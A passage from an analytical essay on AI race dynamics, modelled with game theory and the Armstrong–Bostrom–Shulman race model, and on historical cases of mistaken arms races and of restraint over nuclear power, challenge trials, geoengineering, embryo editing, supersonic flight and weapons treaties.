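Even in a stag hunt, waiting is risky. If *s* is 0.7, waiting together is worth 0.63. You gain 0.13 by waiting if your rival also waits, but you lose 0.21 by waiting if your rival rushes. Waiting is therefore the better choice only if you are at least 62% sure that your rival will wait. If *s* were 0.6, you would need to be 84% sure.

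Fear of the rival makes only a small difference. If you thought a world led by your rival was as bad as extinction, the confidence you needed at an *s* of 0.7 would rise only from 62% to 66%. The game would remain a stag hunt rather than become a prisoner's dilemma, because you would still prefer waiting together to rushing alone.

Verification serves a different purpose in each game. In the stag hunt, it is mainly needed to reassure each side that the other will wait. If inspections raised your confidence in your rival from 50% to 80%, waiting would become the better choice without any threat of punishment. Inspections could also catch cheating early enough for you to respond. If that raised your payoff when your rival cheats from 0.08 to 0.2, you would need to be only 41% sure that your rival would wait for waiting to be the better choice.

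In the prisoner's dilemma, reassurance fails because a country gains by rushing even when it is certain its rival will wait. When *s* is 0.4, each side would gain 0.14 by cheating. If inspectors caught half of all cheats, the penalty would have to exceed 0.28 to deter cheating. Where neither side wants a halt, there would be no halt for inspectors to enforce.

### How racing affects safety

A government that decides to race must also decide how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice as a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team is assigned a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has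 a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If one team succeeds, the others each get 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Teams therefore do not care who wins when *e* is 0, and they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Each team weighs the better chance of winning that it gets from cutting safety against the greater risk that its own AI will fail. When teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, every team chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), or full safety if that formula gives more than 1. Here *n* is the number of teams, *e* is the enmity between them, and *μ* is how much skill matters relative to cutting corners. Safety therefore falls with more rivals or more enmity and rises when skill matters more.

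The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and *μ* is 2:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they can make it safer when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. Weak teams then take the most risks, and a race among five teams will probably have at least one strong team, which can win while being careful. With *μ* at 10, the chance of disaster is about 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

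More surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.1, while one that is at least 1 ahead chooses full safety. Teams that know nothing about capabilities cannot tell when a race is close, so they have less reason to take risks.

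This model leaves out what makes verification useful, so it is weaker evidence against verification than it seems. Its teams choose once and cannot respond to each other, and none of them can stop. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and both firms face a growing risk of ruin when the leading firm's AI gets too far ahead of that research. If the risk is low, the firms always race. If it is high, the leader slows down to let safety research catch up. At levels in between, either outcome is stable. Firms find it harder to hold back when they can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

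An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models a race in which firms that stop can never restart. If each firm learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster is certain. Faster detection does not always help, because a firm that is only moderately confident in its rival may put off stopping if it expects to see quickly whether the rival stops first. Racing also encourages secrecy, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), and secrecy tends to make detection harder.

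What rivals know about each other therefore affects whether they hold back. A leader may be tempted to skip precautions if it knows a competitor is close behind, but it can stop more safely once it knows the competitor has stopped. Ideally, inspectors would report whether a country is obeying the limits without revealing how good its technology is, although the two are hard to separate.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave in an idealised AI race. Players who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and players also responded to their opponent's previous choice. A game like this is only modest evidence about governments, but the results suggest that people's willingness to develop safely depends partly on the competition.

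### A rival that denies the danger

In the games so far, both sides believe in the danger. Carlsmith points out that a government that doesn't believe in it may not even want an agreement under which everyone slows down. The situation is then worse than a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would welcome a treaty that bound them both.

In the worked example, suppose your rival thinks superintelligence carries no risk of extinction. With *s* at 0.7, it values rushing alone at 1 and waiting together at 0.7, so it will rush if it expects you to wait, and it will also rush if it expects you to rush. Since you know this, your best response is to rush too, even though you believe in the danger and would have waited if your rival had shared your view.

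Such a rival might still sign an enforceable treaty. If it thought it had an even chance of winning, it would value a race at 0.6, less than the 0.7 it would get from a joint halt. A government may accept limits because it fears losing the race, even if it does not fear the technology. But if it thought it had an 80% chance of winning, it would value the race at 0.84 and refuse. Inspections would not change its mind. Other countries would need to persuade it of the danger, offer it something in return, or reduce what it would gain from racing.

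The two sides can also agree about the danger and still make different decisions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a state that wins the race has a 15% risk of losing control of superintelligence. It finds four possible situations: both states race, both pause, the choice depends on trust, or the leader pauses while the state that is behind keeps racing.

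In their formulas, whether states race depends heavily on how bad they think losing control would be. If two evenly matched states are fairly sure superintelligence is possible and think the winner will take everything, both race when losing control seems less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they face a stag hunt, in which each prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Above that, each would pause whatever the other did. A state with a large lead already has a good chance of winning, so it has less to gain from risking a loss of control, while its rival has little chance of catching up without taking that risk.

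Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost is rising, and cite opinion polls, open letters from researchers and new government institutes for AI safety. This evidence shows growing concern, but not how a government would weigh a catastrophe against falling behind, which the model depends on.

### Rivals who turned out to be behind

Governments can also be wrong about how fast a rival is moving. Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt reflected a fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022) recounts that Germany decided against an all-out effort in June 1942. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists involved expected a bomb to take three to four years, too long to affect the war. That same year the United States committed to the Manhattan Project, which consumed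 0.4% of its national output in 1944.

The Americans were racing against Germany, which had largely dropped out, and neither side knew what the other had decided. According to the Bulletin, American scientists were nevertheless right to press for the project in 1942, given how little they knew. It can be reasonable to race because of a mistaken belief about a rival, especially when that rival is Nazi Germany.

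The case does not show that the two countries could have agreed to hold back. They were at war, and the Americans could not have trusted a German promise. Fear of Germany had helped start the American project, but the work no longer depended on that fear by the time the mistake was corrected. In late 1944, Allied investigators captured papers showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned from the project, but almost all of his colleagues stayed, and the United States used the bomb against Japan in August 1945.

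The "missile gap" was a similar mistake in peacetime. After the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, many American experts believed it was pulling ahead. John F. Kennedy came to office in 1961 promising to close the gap, as the Institute for Global Affairs' *Don't Mind the Missile Gap* (2024) notes. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) record that a year earlier the agency had expected the Soviet Union to have 150 intercontinental missiles ready to fire by mid-1961, while the Air Force had expected 200 and the Army and Navy 50.

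In September 1961, American intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet long-range missile launchers to between 10 and 25, according to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The Air Force disagreed and still estimated about 50. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear adviser quoted in the Bulletin, remembered the estimate as exactly four missiles. The declassified text gives the higher range, but even 25 was fewer than the roughly 40 missiles that Ellsberg says the United States had.

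The Soviet Union had encouraged the error. According to the 1961 estimate, Soviet propaganda had "assiduously cultivated an image of great ICBM strength". A country that is behind has good reason to look strong because doing so may deter an attack, but it may also persuade a stronger rival to race.

However, the missile gap does not show that the Soviet Union was willing to hold back. According to the same estimate, it had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within range of Western Europe. Soviet leaders also wanted several hundred intercontinental missiles, according to the estimate, and had built few only because the first model was cumbersome and a better one was on the way. Accurate intelligence could have justified a slower American build-up, but it probably would not have ended the competition.

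American analysts then made the opposite mistake. Wohlstetter (1974) reviewed a decade of official predictions and found that the United States had regularly underestimated how many missiles and bombers the Soviet Union would have. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* explains that forecasters had not realised how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missiles. The American build-up, which was partly a response to a Soviet lead that did not exist, may therefore have helped the Soviet Union to take the lead later.

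A search for mistaken races will find cases in which the rival was behind, so these two examples cannot show how often such fears are wrong. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, but in September the CIA still thought 1953 was the most likely date for it. A government that always assumed its rivals were slower than they seemed would have been badly surprised.

The United States corrected the missile estimate largely with photographs that its first spy satellites could take without Soviet permission. Software is harder to count than missile launchers. The Bulletin cites the AI expert Missy Cummings, who warns that a country can fake advances in AI fairly easily, and that its rivals might then spend heavily to match an ability that nobody has.

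## Valuable civilian technologies that regulation held back

Rivalry between states creates less pressure to develop most civilian technologies than to develop weapons, because cheaper electricity or a faster airliner does not help a state conquer its neighbour. The incentive to develop civilian technologies comes from profit or the lives they might save, and regulators have sometimes resisted both incentives for decades.

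In 2023 Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts published studies of three such cases: nuclear power, vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, and geoengineering. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* sets a strict standard, under which somebody must have had reason to expect substantial value from a technology and gone without it because of harms that would mostly fall on other people. Whether a case qualifies depends on who was tempted, whether they could have kept the value, whether they had a substitute, how long the restraint lasted and whether anyone has reversed it. The same questions apply to human cloning, edited embryos and supersonic airliners.

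### Nuclear power

In the 1960s the US Atomic Energy Commission planned for a thousand nuclear power plants by 2000, according to *The axis of US decline*. The country ended up with about a hundred reactors. According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. American companies have started and finished only two reactors since 1978, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

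The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept tightening its safety rules, sometimes while a plant was half built, and power companies stopped ordering reactors, although no federal law forbade new ones. Researchers disagree about how much of the rise in reactor costs the rules caused. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* attributes the entire increase, which it puts at tenfold, to safety oversight.

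That probably attributes too much to regulation. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) analysed five decades of American data in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* and found that more than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs outside the standard reactor hardware, such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. MIT News summarised their view of regulation as one of numerous factors. Van Doren's review of the paper, *Nuclear Power*, emphasises that workers installed materials more and more slowly. But a crew waiting for an inspector or a revised drawing also installs less concrete, so regulation may have caused some of the lost productivity, which makes its share of the cost increase hard to isolate.

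The rise in cost had a lasting effect because technologies usually get cheaper as people build more of them. Economists measure this with a learning rate, the fraction by which the cost falls each time cumulative capacity doubles. In *Nuclear power learning rates*, Lang (2016) calculated a rate of 23% for American reactors until about 1970 and minus 94% afterwards, meaning that the cost rose by 94% with each doubling. Three doublings would cut the cost to 46% of its starting level at the earlier rate and multiply it by more than seven at the later one.

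Regulation that makes nuclear plants expensive can also keep them expensive, because builders with fewer orders get less practice and try out fewer designs. The high costs then discourage further orders. Lang's *Forgone benefits of disruption to nuclear power since late-1960's* (2017) extends the early trends to the present and concludes that nuclear power could now cost about a tenth of what it does, and could have prevented up to 10 million deaths between 1980 and 2015.

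Lang's claim about cost is more plausible than it sounds. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* reports that American costs rose from roughly $1,000 per kilowatt in the 1960s to nearly $11,000 for later plants, so holding costs steady would have achieved most of what Lang describes. Still, Lang assumes that the trends of a very young industry would have lasted for decades, and manufacturers had sold some of the early plants at a loss to win customers. Eash-Gates and colleagues also found that American plants built to an existing design cost more than the first plant of that design, so practice alone was evidently not enough to lower costs. Builders may learn to cut costs only when the rules and the drawings stay the same from one plant to the next.

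If costs had risen this steeply everywhere, the cause might be nuclear technology rather than American regulation. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected the costs of 349 reactors in several countries. The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, by one of the three, argues that costs escalated dramatically only in the United States. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, accused Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus of using data selectively and of relying on "overnight" costs, which leave out interest.

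Interest matters when judging regulation because delay is one of regulation's main effects. If a company borrows at 8% a year and spends the money evenly during construction, interest adds about 22% to the cost of a plant that takes five years to build and about 88% to the cost of one that takes fifteen. American construction times rose from roughly five years to roughly fifteen. Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017) replied in *Apples and oranges* that their critics had mixed up different measures, such as the trend in actual costs and the gap between estimates and final bills.

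Going by Lang's figures, the truth seems to lie somewhere in between. After about 1970, costs rose most in the United States, but each doubling of capacity also raised them by 82% in Germany and by 23 to 56% in the other countries studied, except South Korea. According to AEI, an American think tank, costs rose less in France than in the United States.

France and Italy made opposite choices about nuclear power. After the 1973 oil crisis, the French government announced a huge reactor-building programme without a public or parliamentary debate, and France came to get about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power. In Italy, between 70 and 80% of voters took the anti-nuclear side in a 1987 referendum, the year after the Chernobyl disaster. Italy had shut all four of its plants by 1990, though it could buy electricity from France. A later government put the cost of that decision at more than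 €50 billion and began planning new reactors, but 94% of voters rejected the plan in 2011, just after the Fukushima accident.

American power companies clearly expected to gain from nuclear power, since they ordered about 250 reactors, but they cancelled nearly half. Regulation did not cause all of the cancellations, because demand for electricity grew much more slowly after 1973 than the companies had planned for. AI Impacts estimates that under better rules nuclear electricity could cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than electricity from coal. Switching a fifth of American generation from coal to nuclear would then save $16 billion a year and around 20,000 lives. But replacing gas would save almost no money, and power companies earn nothing from preventing deaths.

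Governments are now trying to undo some of this. Italy's government approved a draft law in 2025 that would allow nuclear power again. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months of an application, and gave it until November 2026 to rewrite its rules. The stated aim is to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050. Trump also told the commission to reconsider its assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation carries some risk. Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), in *Fission for Algorithms*, defend the existing radiation standards and warn against using generative AI to speed up licensing. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry* criticizes the revival for almost exclusively serving AI companies' demand for power.

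New rules will not quickly restore the lost experience in building reactors. The two new reactors at Vogtle cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate, partly because hardly anyone in the United States had built a reactor for a generation.

### Trials that infect volunteers

In the last stage of an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers give thousands of people either the vaccine or a placebo and wait to see who falls ill. In a human challenge trial, they deliberately infect volunteers, which takes fewer people and about two months. AI Impacts (2023) estimates that challenge trials could have brought Covid-19 vaccines forward by two months. Heninger estimates that this would have saved $0.8 to $1.8 trillion and 90,000 to 110,000 American lives, based on spreading the total American cost of the pandemic evenly over 25 months. Comparing deaths in the first and second years of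 the pandemic instead gives only about 20,000 lives saved. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites a separate estimate of one to eight months saved.

The two-month figure generously assumes that preparation for a challenge trial would have finished by July 2020. Scientists first have to produce the virus to medical standards, find a dose that causes only mild illness and prepare secure wards, which Heninger writes takes at least eight months. If they had started in January 2020, when Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, they would have finished in September and had results in November, the same month the ordinary trials reported. A bolder plan, exposing volunteers directly to Covid patients, might have saved six months, but Heninger calls this very speculative.

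The main obstacle in this account is the institutional review board, an ethics committee that must approve medical research on people. Congress established the boards in 1974 after a series of scandals, including the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. Researchers cannot appeal against a board's decision. A board shares the blame if a volunteer dies but gets little of the credit if a vaccine arrives early, so it will tend to be cautious even when caution causes far more deaths than it prevents.

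The boards do allow some challenge trials. Researchers ran at least 60 between 1970 and 2018, covering 25 pathogens. A Covid trial was harder to justify in early 2020 because doctors had no reliable treatment for a volunteer who became seriously ill. AI Impacts infers the boards' influence largely from their incentives, which is weaker evidence than a record of refusals would be.

Nearly 40,000 people from over 160 countries expressed interest in volunteering for COVID-19 human challenge trials (Plotkin and Morrison 2022, *Human challenge trials hold promise for next-generation COVID vaccines*). *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies* (Rosenheck 2022) traces three major efforts to set up trials, one involving the drug company Johnson & Johnson. British researchers completed the first trial, with 36 volunteers aged 18 to 30, and published the results in March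 2022, more than a year after regulators had approved the first vaccines (Rohrig and Eyal, *A new day for human challenge trials?*). The United States ran none. The restraint was brief, and ordinary trials were a good substitute because so many people were catching the disease that those trials finished in four months.

### Cooling the planet

Large volcanic eruptions cool the Earth by throwing sulphur high into the atmosphere, where it forms particles that reflect sunlight. Aircraft could do the same deliberately. AI Impacts estimates that this form of solar geoengineering would directly cost $1 to $10 billion a year and bring worldwide benefits of $1 to $10 trillion a year by mid-century.

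No single actor would receive close to the full benefit. Heninger estimates that a large country might gain about $10 billion a year, at most a hundredth of the total. A coastal city could build flood defences for the same money or less, and an oil company would roughly break even while risking a backlash. Countries also have reason to worry about side effects. Climate models consistently show that the particles would lower average temperatures within months, but give conflicting results on whether some regions would get more or less rain (Lazard, 2026, in *Planetary Power*).

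Scientists, more than regulators, held back research on solar geoengineering. Before 2006 they published only one or two papers on it a year, because colleagues regarded the subject as taboo. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, who had won a Nobel Prize for work on the ozone layer, published an essay taking the idea seriously. According to the literary magazine VQR, many atmospheric scientists had opposed its publication even after peer review. The essay broke the taboo, and by 2009 scientists were publishing more than 50 papers a year.

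Outdoor experiments were easier to stop. Harvard researchers planned to release a small amount of reflective dust from a balloon and study how it behaved. In 2021 they called off a first test flight in northern Sweden, which would have released nothing, after Indigenous Sámi representatives and environmental groups objected. Harvard ended the project in 2024. An opinion piece in the Bangkok Post blames activists for making the research impossible. As with nuclear power, the restraint partly sustained itself, because opponents argued that the technique hadn't been shown to be safe, and showing that would have required experiments.

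AI Impacts is not surprised that no government has deployed the technology, because it works within months and warming has not yet become very damaging. The lack of research is therefore better evidence of restraint than the lack of deployment.

The restraint on geoengineering is now weakening. *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (Heatmap News, 2026) reports that more than 250 people attended a summit on the subject in Reykjavik in October 2026. A few years earlier, hundreds of researchers had signed a call to end public funding for such work. ARIA, a British government research agency, committed about £57 million to the field in 2025, including money for small outdoor experiments. In October 2026, German students used a balloon to fly an experiment on chalk particles and sunlight from northern Sweden, according to *Von Mikroplastik in der Luft bis zum Strahlenschutz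 mit Pilzen* (2026).

Entrepreneurs care less than academics about what climate scientists think of them. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, releases sulphur dioxide from balloons and sells "cooling credits". Green Prophet's *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (2026) reports that it took in $10,328 in November 2026 and had enough cash for another 13 months. Stardust, a more serious Israeli-American company, has raised $75 million to develop its own particles and a way of spreading them from aircraft, according to Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026). It hopes to sell the system to governments. Neither company has enough money to cool the planet. Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) describes research suggesting that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature.

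Tennessee, Louisiana and Florida have formally banned geoengineering, and in the 2026 session legislators in 29 states introduced 70 more bills, only one of which passed, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research*. Many supporters of the bills confuse geoengineering with "chemtrails", a conspiracy theory about the trails behind aircraft. The federation points out that nobody was doing geoengineering in Florida when the state banned it. There is no equivalent international ban, as the United Nations Environment Assembly has considered two resolutions and adopted neither.

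### Cloning and edited embryos

In 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Many governments soon banned cloning people. In 2005 the United Nations General Assembly voted 84 to 34 for a non-binding declaration against human cloning. The United States still has no federal law against it, although the Food and Drug Administration claims authority over any attempt.

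The lack of a confirmed human clone after nearly thirty years is weak evidence that restraint works, because few people wanted one. When Chinese scientists cloned monkeys, they had to put 79 embryos into 21 surrogate mothers to get two living babies. A clinic with those odds would struggle to find customers, because most infertile couples have safer ways to have a child. Barnett and colleagues also argue that cloning offers no quick competitive advantage, which is another reason not to treat it as a hard test of restraint.

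Editing an embryo's genes could spare a child and all of that child's descendants an inherited disease, and might one day let parents choose other traits. In *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (2020), Françoise Baylis and colleagues reviewed the rules in 106 countries and found that 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Five of those 75 allowed exceptions, and no country explicitly permitted the practice. The rules were looser for laboratory research on embryos that would never be used to start a pregnancy, which 11 countries expressly allowed and 23 prohibited.

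The rules had already failed once. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third child from the experiment was born the next year. Other scientists condemned his work, partly because doctors could already prevent a father with HIV from infecting his children. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan for practising medicine illegally, and found that he and his colleagues had forged ethical review documents. Chinese law had been vague, so the government tightened it, and since March 2021 implanting an edited or cloned human embryo has carried a sentence of up to seven years.

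Scientists then seem to have held back again. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos to prevent deafness, but Russia's health ministry called this premature and he did not go ahead. In late 2025, the three children from He Jiankui's experiments were still the only people publicly known to have been born from gene-edited embryos.

The legal position has shifted a little since the review by Baylis and colleagues. South Africa's 2024 research guidelines set out conditions for heritable editing, even though the country's health law appears to forbid it. In the United States, the barrier is a clause that Congress has added to the budget every year since 2015, which stops the drug regulator from considering an application. A future Congress could lift the barrier by leaving the clause out.

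Companies are preparing for that possibility. At least two American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, said in 2025 that they were working towards safe embryo editing. Preventive had raised about $30 million, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it had looked into working in the United Arab Emirates. Also in 2025, three organisations representing gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium.

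Parents can already avoid passing on most inherited diseases without editing embryos, because a clinic can test several embryos and implant one without the faulty gene. Screening does not help the few couples who cannot produce a healthy embryo, and it cannot add a trait that neither parent carries. If editing becomes safe, the demand that screening cannot meet will put more pressure on the bans than they have faced so far.

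### Supersonic flight over land

An aircraft flying faster than sound produces a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a boom. In 1964 American officials had military jets make more than 1,200 booms over Oklahoma City in six months, and over a quarter of the residents they surveyed said they could not learn to live with the noise. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land in the United States.

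Aircraft makers and airlines wanted supersonic airliners, but the ban was only one of their problems. Congress stopped funding an American one in 1971. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy its British-French rival, Concorde, in January 1973, three months before the ban took effect. Regulators had proposed the ban in 1970, however, so the airlines may have seen it coming. Concorde burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet to save them a few hours. Airlines flew only 14 Concordes, mostly across the Atlantic, and stopped in 2003.

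The rule also had the flaw that Gans found in bans generally. It limited speed instead of noise, so a company that designed a quieter supersonic aircraft still could not have flown it over the country. That removed much of the reward for reducing the noise that had led to the ban. In January 2025 the American company Boom flew a small test aircraft faster than sound without an audible boom on the ground, by choosing a speed and altitude at which the atmosphere bends the shock wave upwards. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the aviation regulator to repeal the ban, which had lasted 52 years, and replace it with a noise standard. Nobody will know how much demand the ban held back until tickets are sold for a new supersonic airliner.

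### Who could have kept the value

According to AI Impacts, the main reason to doubt that its three cases show strong resistance to temptation is that it is unclear who stood to gain from the technologies. A technology can be worth a trillion dollars to the world but only ten billion to anyone who could build it. If that was true in these cases, regulators were working against a much weaker incentive than the estimates of total value suggest.

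The group's own writings differ on how much the vaccine makers could have gained from moving faster. Heninger argues in a case study that Pfizer or Moderna could have made billions of dollars in extra profit by finishing two months earlier. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* doubts this, because demand for vaccines was not changing that quickly. The doubt seems only partly right. Governments had ordered hundreds of millions of doses in advance, so an earlier approval would mostly have brought the same sales forward, but a company that beat its rival by two months might have won some of the rival's orders.

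The objection is strongest for geoengineering, where nearly all of the benefit would go to people outside the country that paid. It is weaker for nuclear power, because the power companies' orders show that they expected to profit, and voters in Germany and Italy gave up cheaper electricity they would have used themselves. AI Impacts cites an estimate that closing half of Germany's reactors added $1.6 billion a year in running costs alone and caused about 1,100 early deaths a year from air pollution. Governments can also pursue benefits that no company could collect, as they did by subsidising solar panels and paying for vaccines.

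The objection barely applies to embryo editing, since a clinic could charge parents directly. But the technique is not yet safe enough to sell, so the bans have so far held back a product that hardly anyone could have offered responsibly. None of the six technologies offers a large reward that its builder could keep while also being proven feasible and having no good substitute.

| Technology | Who was tempted | Could they have kept the value? | Substitute | How long restraint lasted | Has it been undone? |
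|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Power companies and governments | Partly: cheaper electricity, but not the health benefits | Coal, gas, imports | Over 40 years in the US; since 1987 in Italy | The US is loosening its rules; Italy has drafted a law |
| Covid challenge trials | Drug companies, governments and volunteers | Doubtful for companies | Ordinary trials | Until after the first vaccines | In Britain, but not in the US |
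| Solar geoengineering | Large countries, now also start-ups | Only a small part | Cutting emissions and adapting, both slower or dearer | Research taboo until 2006; no large-scale use yet | Research is growing, but some US states have new bans |
| Human cloning | Very few people | Yes, but it was small | Other fertility treatment | Since 1997 | No |
| Heritable genome editing | Some parents, scientists and start-ups | Yes, if it becomes safe | Embryo screening, for most diseases | Broken in 2018, then restored | Not yet, but companies are trying |
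| Supersonic flight over US land | Aircraft makers and airlines | Yes, if fares covered the fuel | Ordinary jets | 52 years | The president ordered repeal in 2025 |

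## Weapons that treaties tried to prohibit

Weapons are the hardest technology for governments to give up, because a government that secretly keeps a weapon after its rivals have disarmed may be able to coerce them.

### Nuclear weapons

In March 1963 President Kennedy told reporters he could imagine a president in the 1970s facing a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed countries. Four countries had nuclear weapons then, and nine have them now. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) cites an estimate that the nine held 12,241 warheads in January 2025, about 90% of them American or Russian.

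The main barrier to the further spread of nuclear weapons is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. It recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections of their civilian nuclear plants. In return, they may use nuclear power, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left.

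*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), a survey of attempts to restrict weapons since ancient times, reports that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is credited with containing or reversing the nuclear ambitions of Libya, Syria, South Korea, Iran and South Africa. Air strikes also played a part in Syria and Iran. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025.

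Other countries gave up nuclear weapons, or programmes to build them, for various reasons. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990, when Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola and the white government was preparing to give up power. South Korea dropped its programme in the 1970s under heavy pressure from its protector, the United States. Argentina and Brazil had each feared that the other was working towards a bomb. In 1991, after civilians had replaced their military rulers, they agreed to inspect each other's nuclear plants. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan inherited Soviet warheads, for which Moscow kept the launch codes, and had sent them all to Russia by 1996. Libya traded an unfinished programme for an end to sanctions in 2003.

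For an ally such as South Korea, American protection provided much of the security of a bomb at a far lower cost. Barnett and colleagues accept that governments can hold a technology back when there is a substitute like this. Countries without a protector have less reason to feel safe without a bomb. Any government now thinking of giving up a nuclear programme knows what happened to Ukraine and Libya. Russia promised in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders, then invaded in 2014 and again in 2022. Rebels with NATO air support overthrew Libya's ruler in 2011.

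Determinists and their critics both cite nuclear weapons, and the history partly supports each side. Nobody prevented the bomb, all five powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have kept it, and only South Africa has dismantled an arsenal it built itself. But competition has not forced every country to adopt it. More than 180 countries live without the most powerful weapon ever made, including rich ones such as Germany and Japan that could probably build it, although the difficulty of making the explosive material has stopped many others. Having only nine nuclear-armed countries is a good result if the risk grows with the number of owners, but a poor one if a single owner is enough to cause a catastrophe.

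Limits on existing nuclear arsenals have fared worse than limits on the spread of nuclear weapons. American and Soviet leaders negotiated a series of treaties from 1972, and the world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s. Most of those treaties are no longer in force. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists three abandoned agreements, on intermediate-range missiles, observation flights and conventional forces in Europe. New START, which capped each side's deployed long-range warheads at 1,550, expired in February 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's inspections.

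The NPT still had 191 members in May 2026, according to Việt Nam News' *11th NPT Review Conference under Việt Nam’s presidency concludes* (2026). That month its members failed to agree on a final document at their five-yearly review, as they had in 2015 and 2022. Goodman's *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) attributes the failure to a deadlock over Iran. Negotiators had already weakened the text by removing a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START. In November, Khotcholava's *The fault lines that persist six months on* (2026) found members still divided over disarmament, proliferation and the peaceful use of nuclear energy.

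### Gas and germs

In 1899, before anyone had used poison gas on a large scale, European governments signed a declaration at The Hague prohibiting projectiles that spread asphyxiating gases. In August 1914 French troops tried tear-gas grenades, which had little effect in the open air. Germany then fired thousands of shells filled with irritants, also without result. At Bolimów in January 1915, the contents of 18,000 shells turned to liquid in the cold.

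On 22 April 1915, at Ypres, German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine towards the French lines. The gas killed or injured about 6,000 French troops. Germany answered protests by arguing that the declaration covered projectiles, not canisters. Within months Britain was releasing chlorine too, and before long both sides were openly violating the declaration by firing gas shells. Gas killed about 90,000 people in the war, less than 1% of the dead, and had little effect on the outcome.

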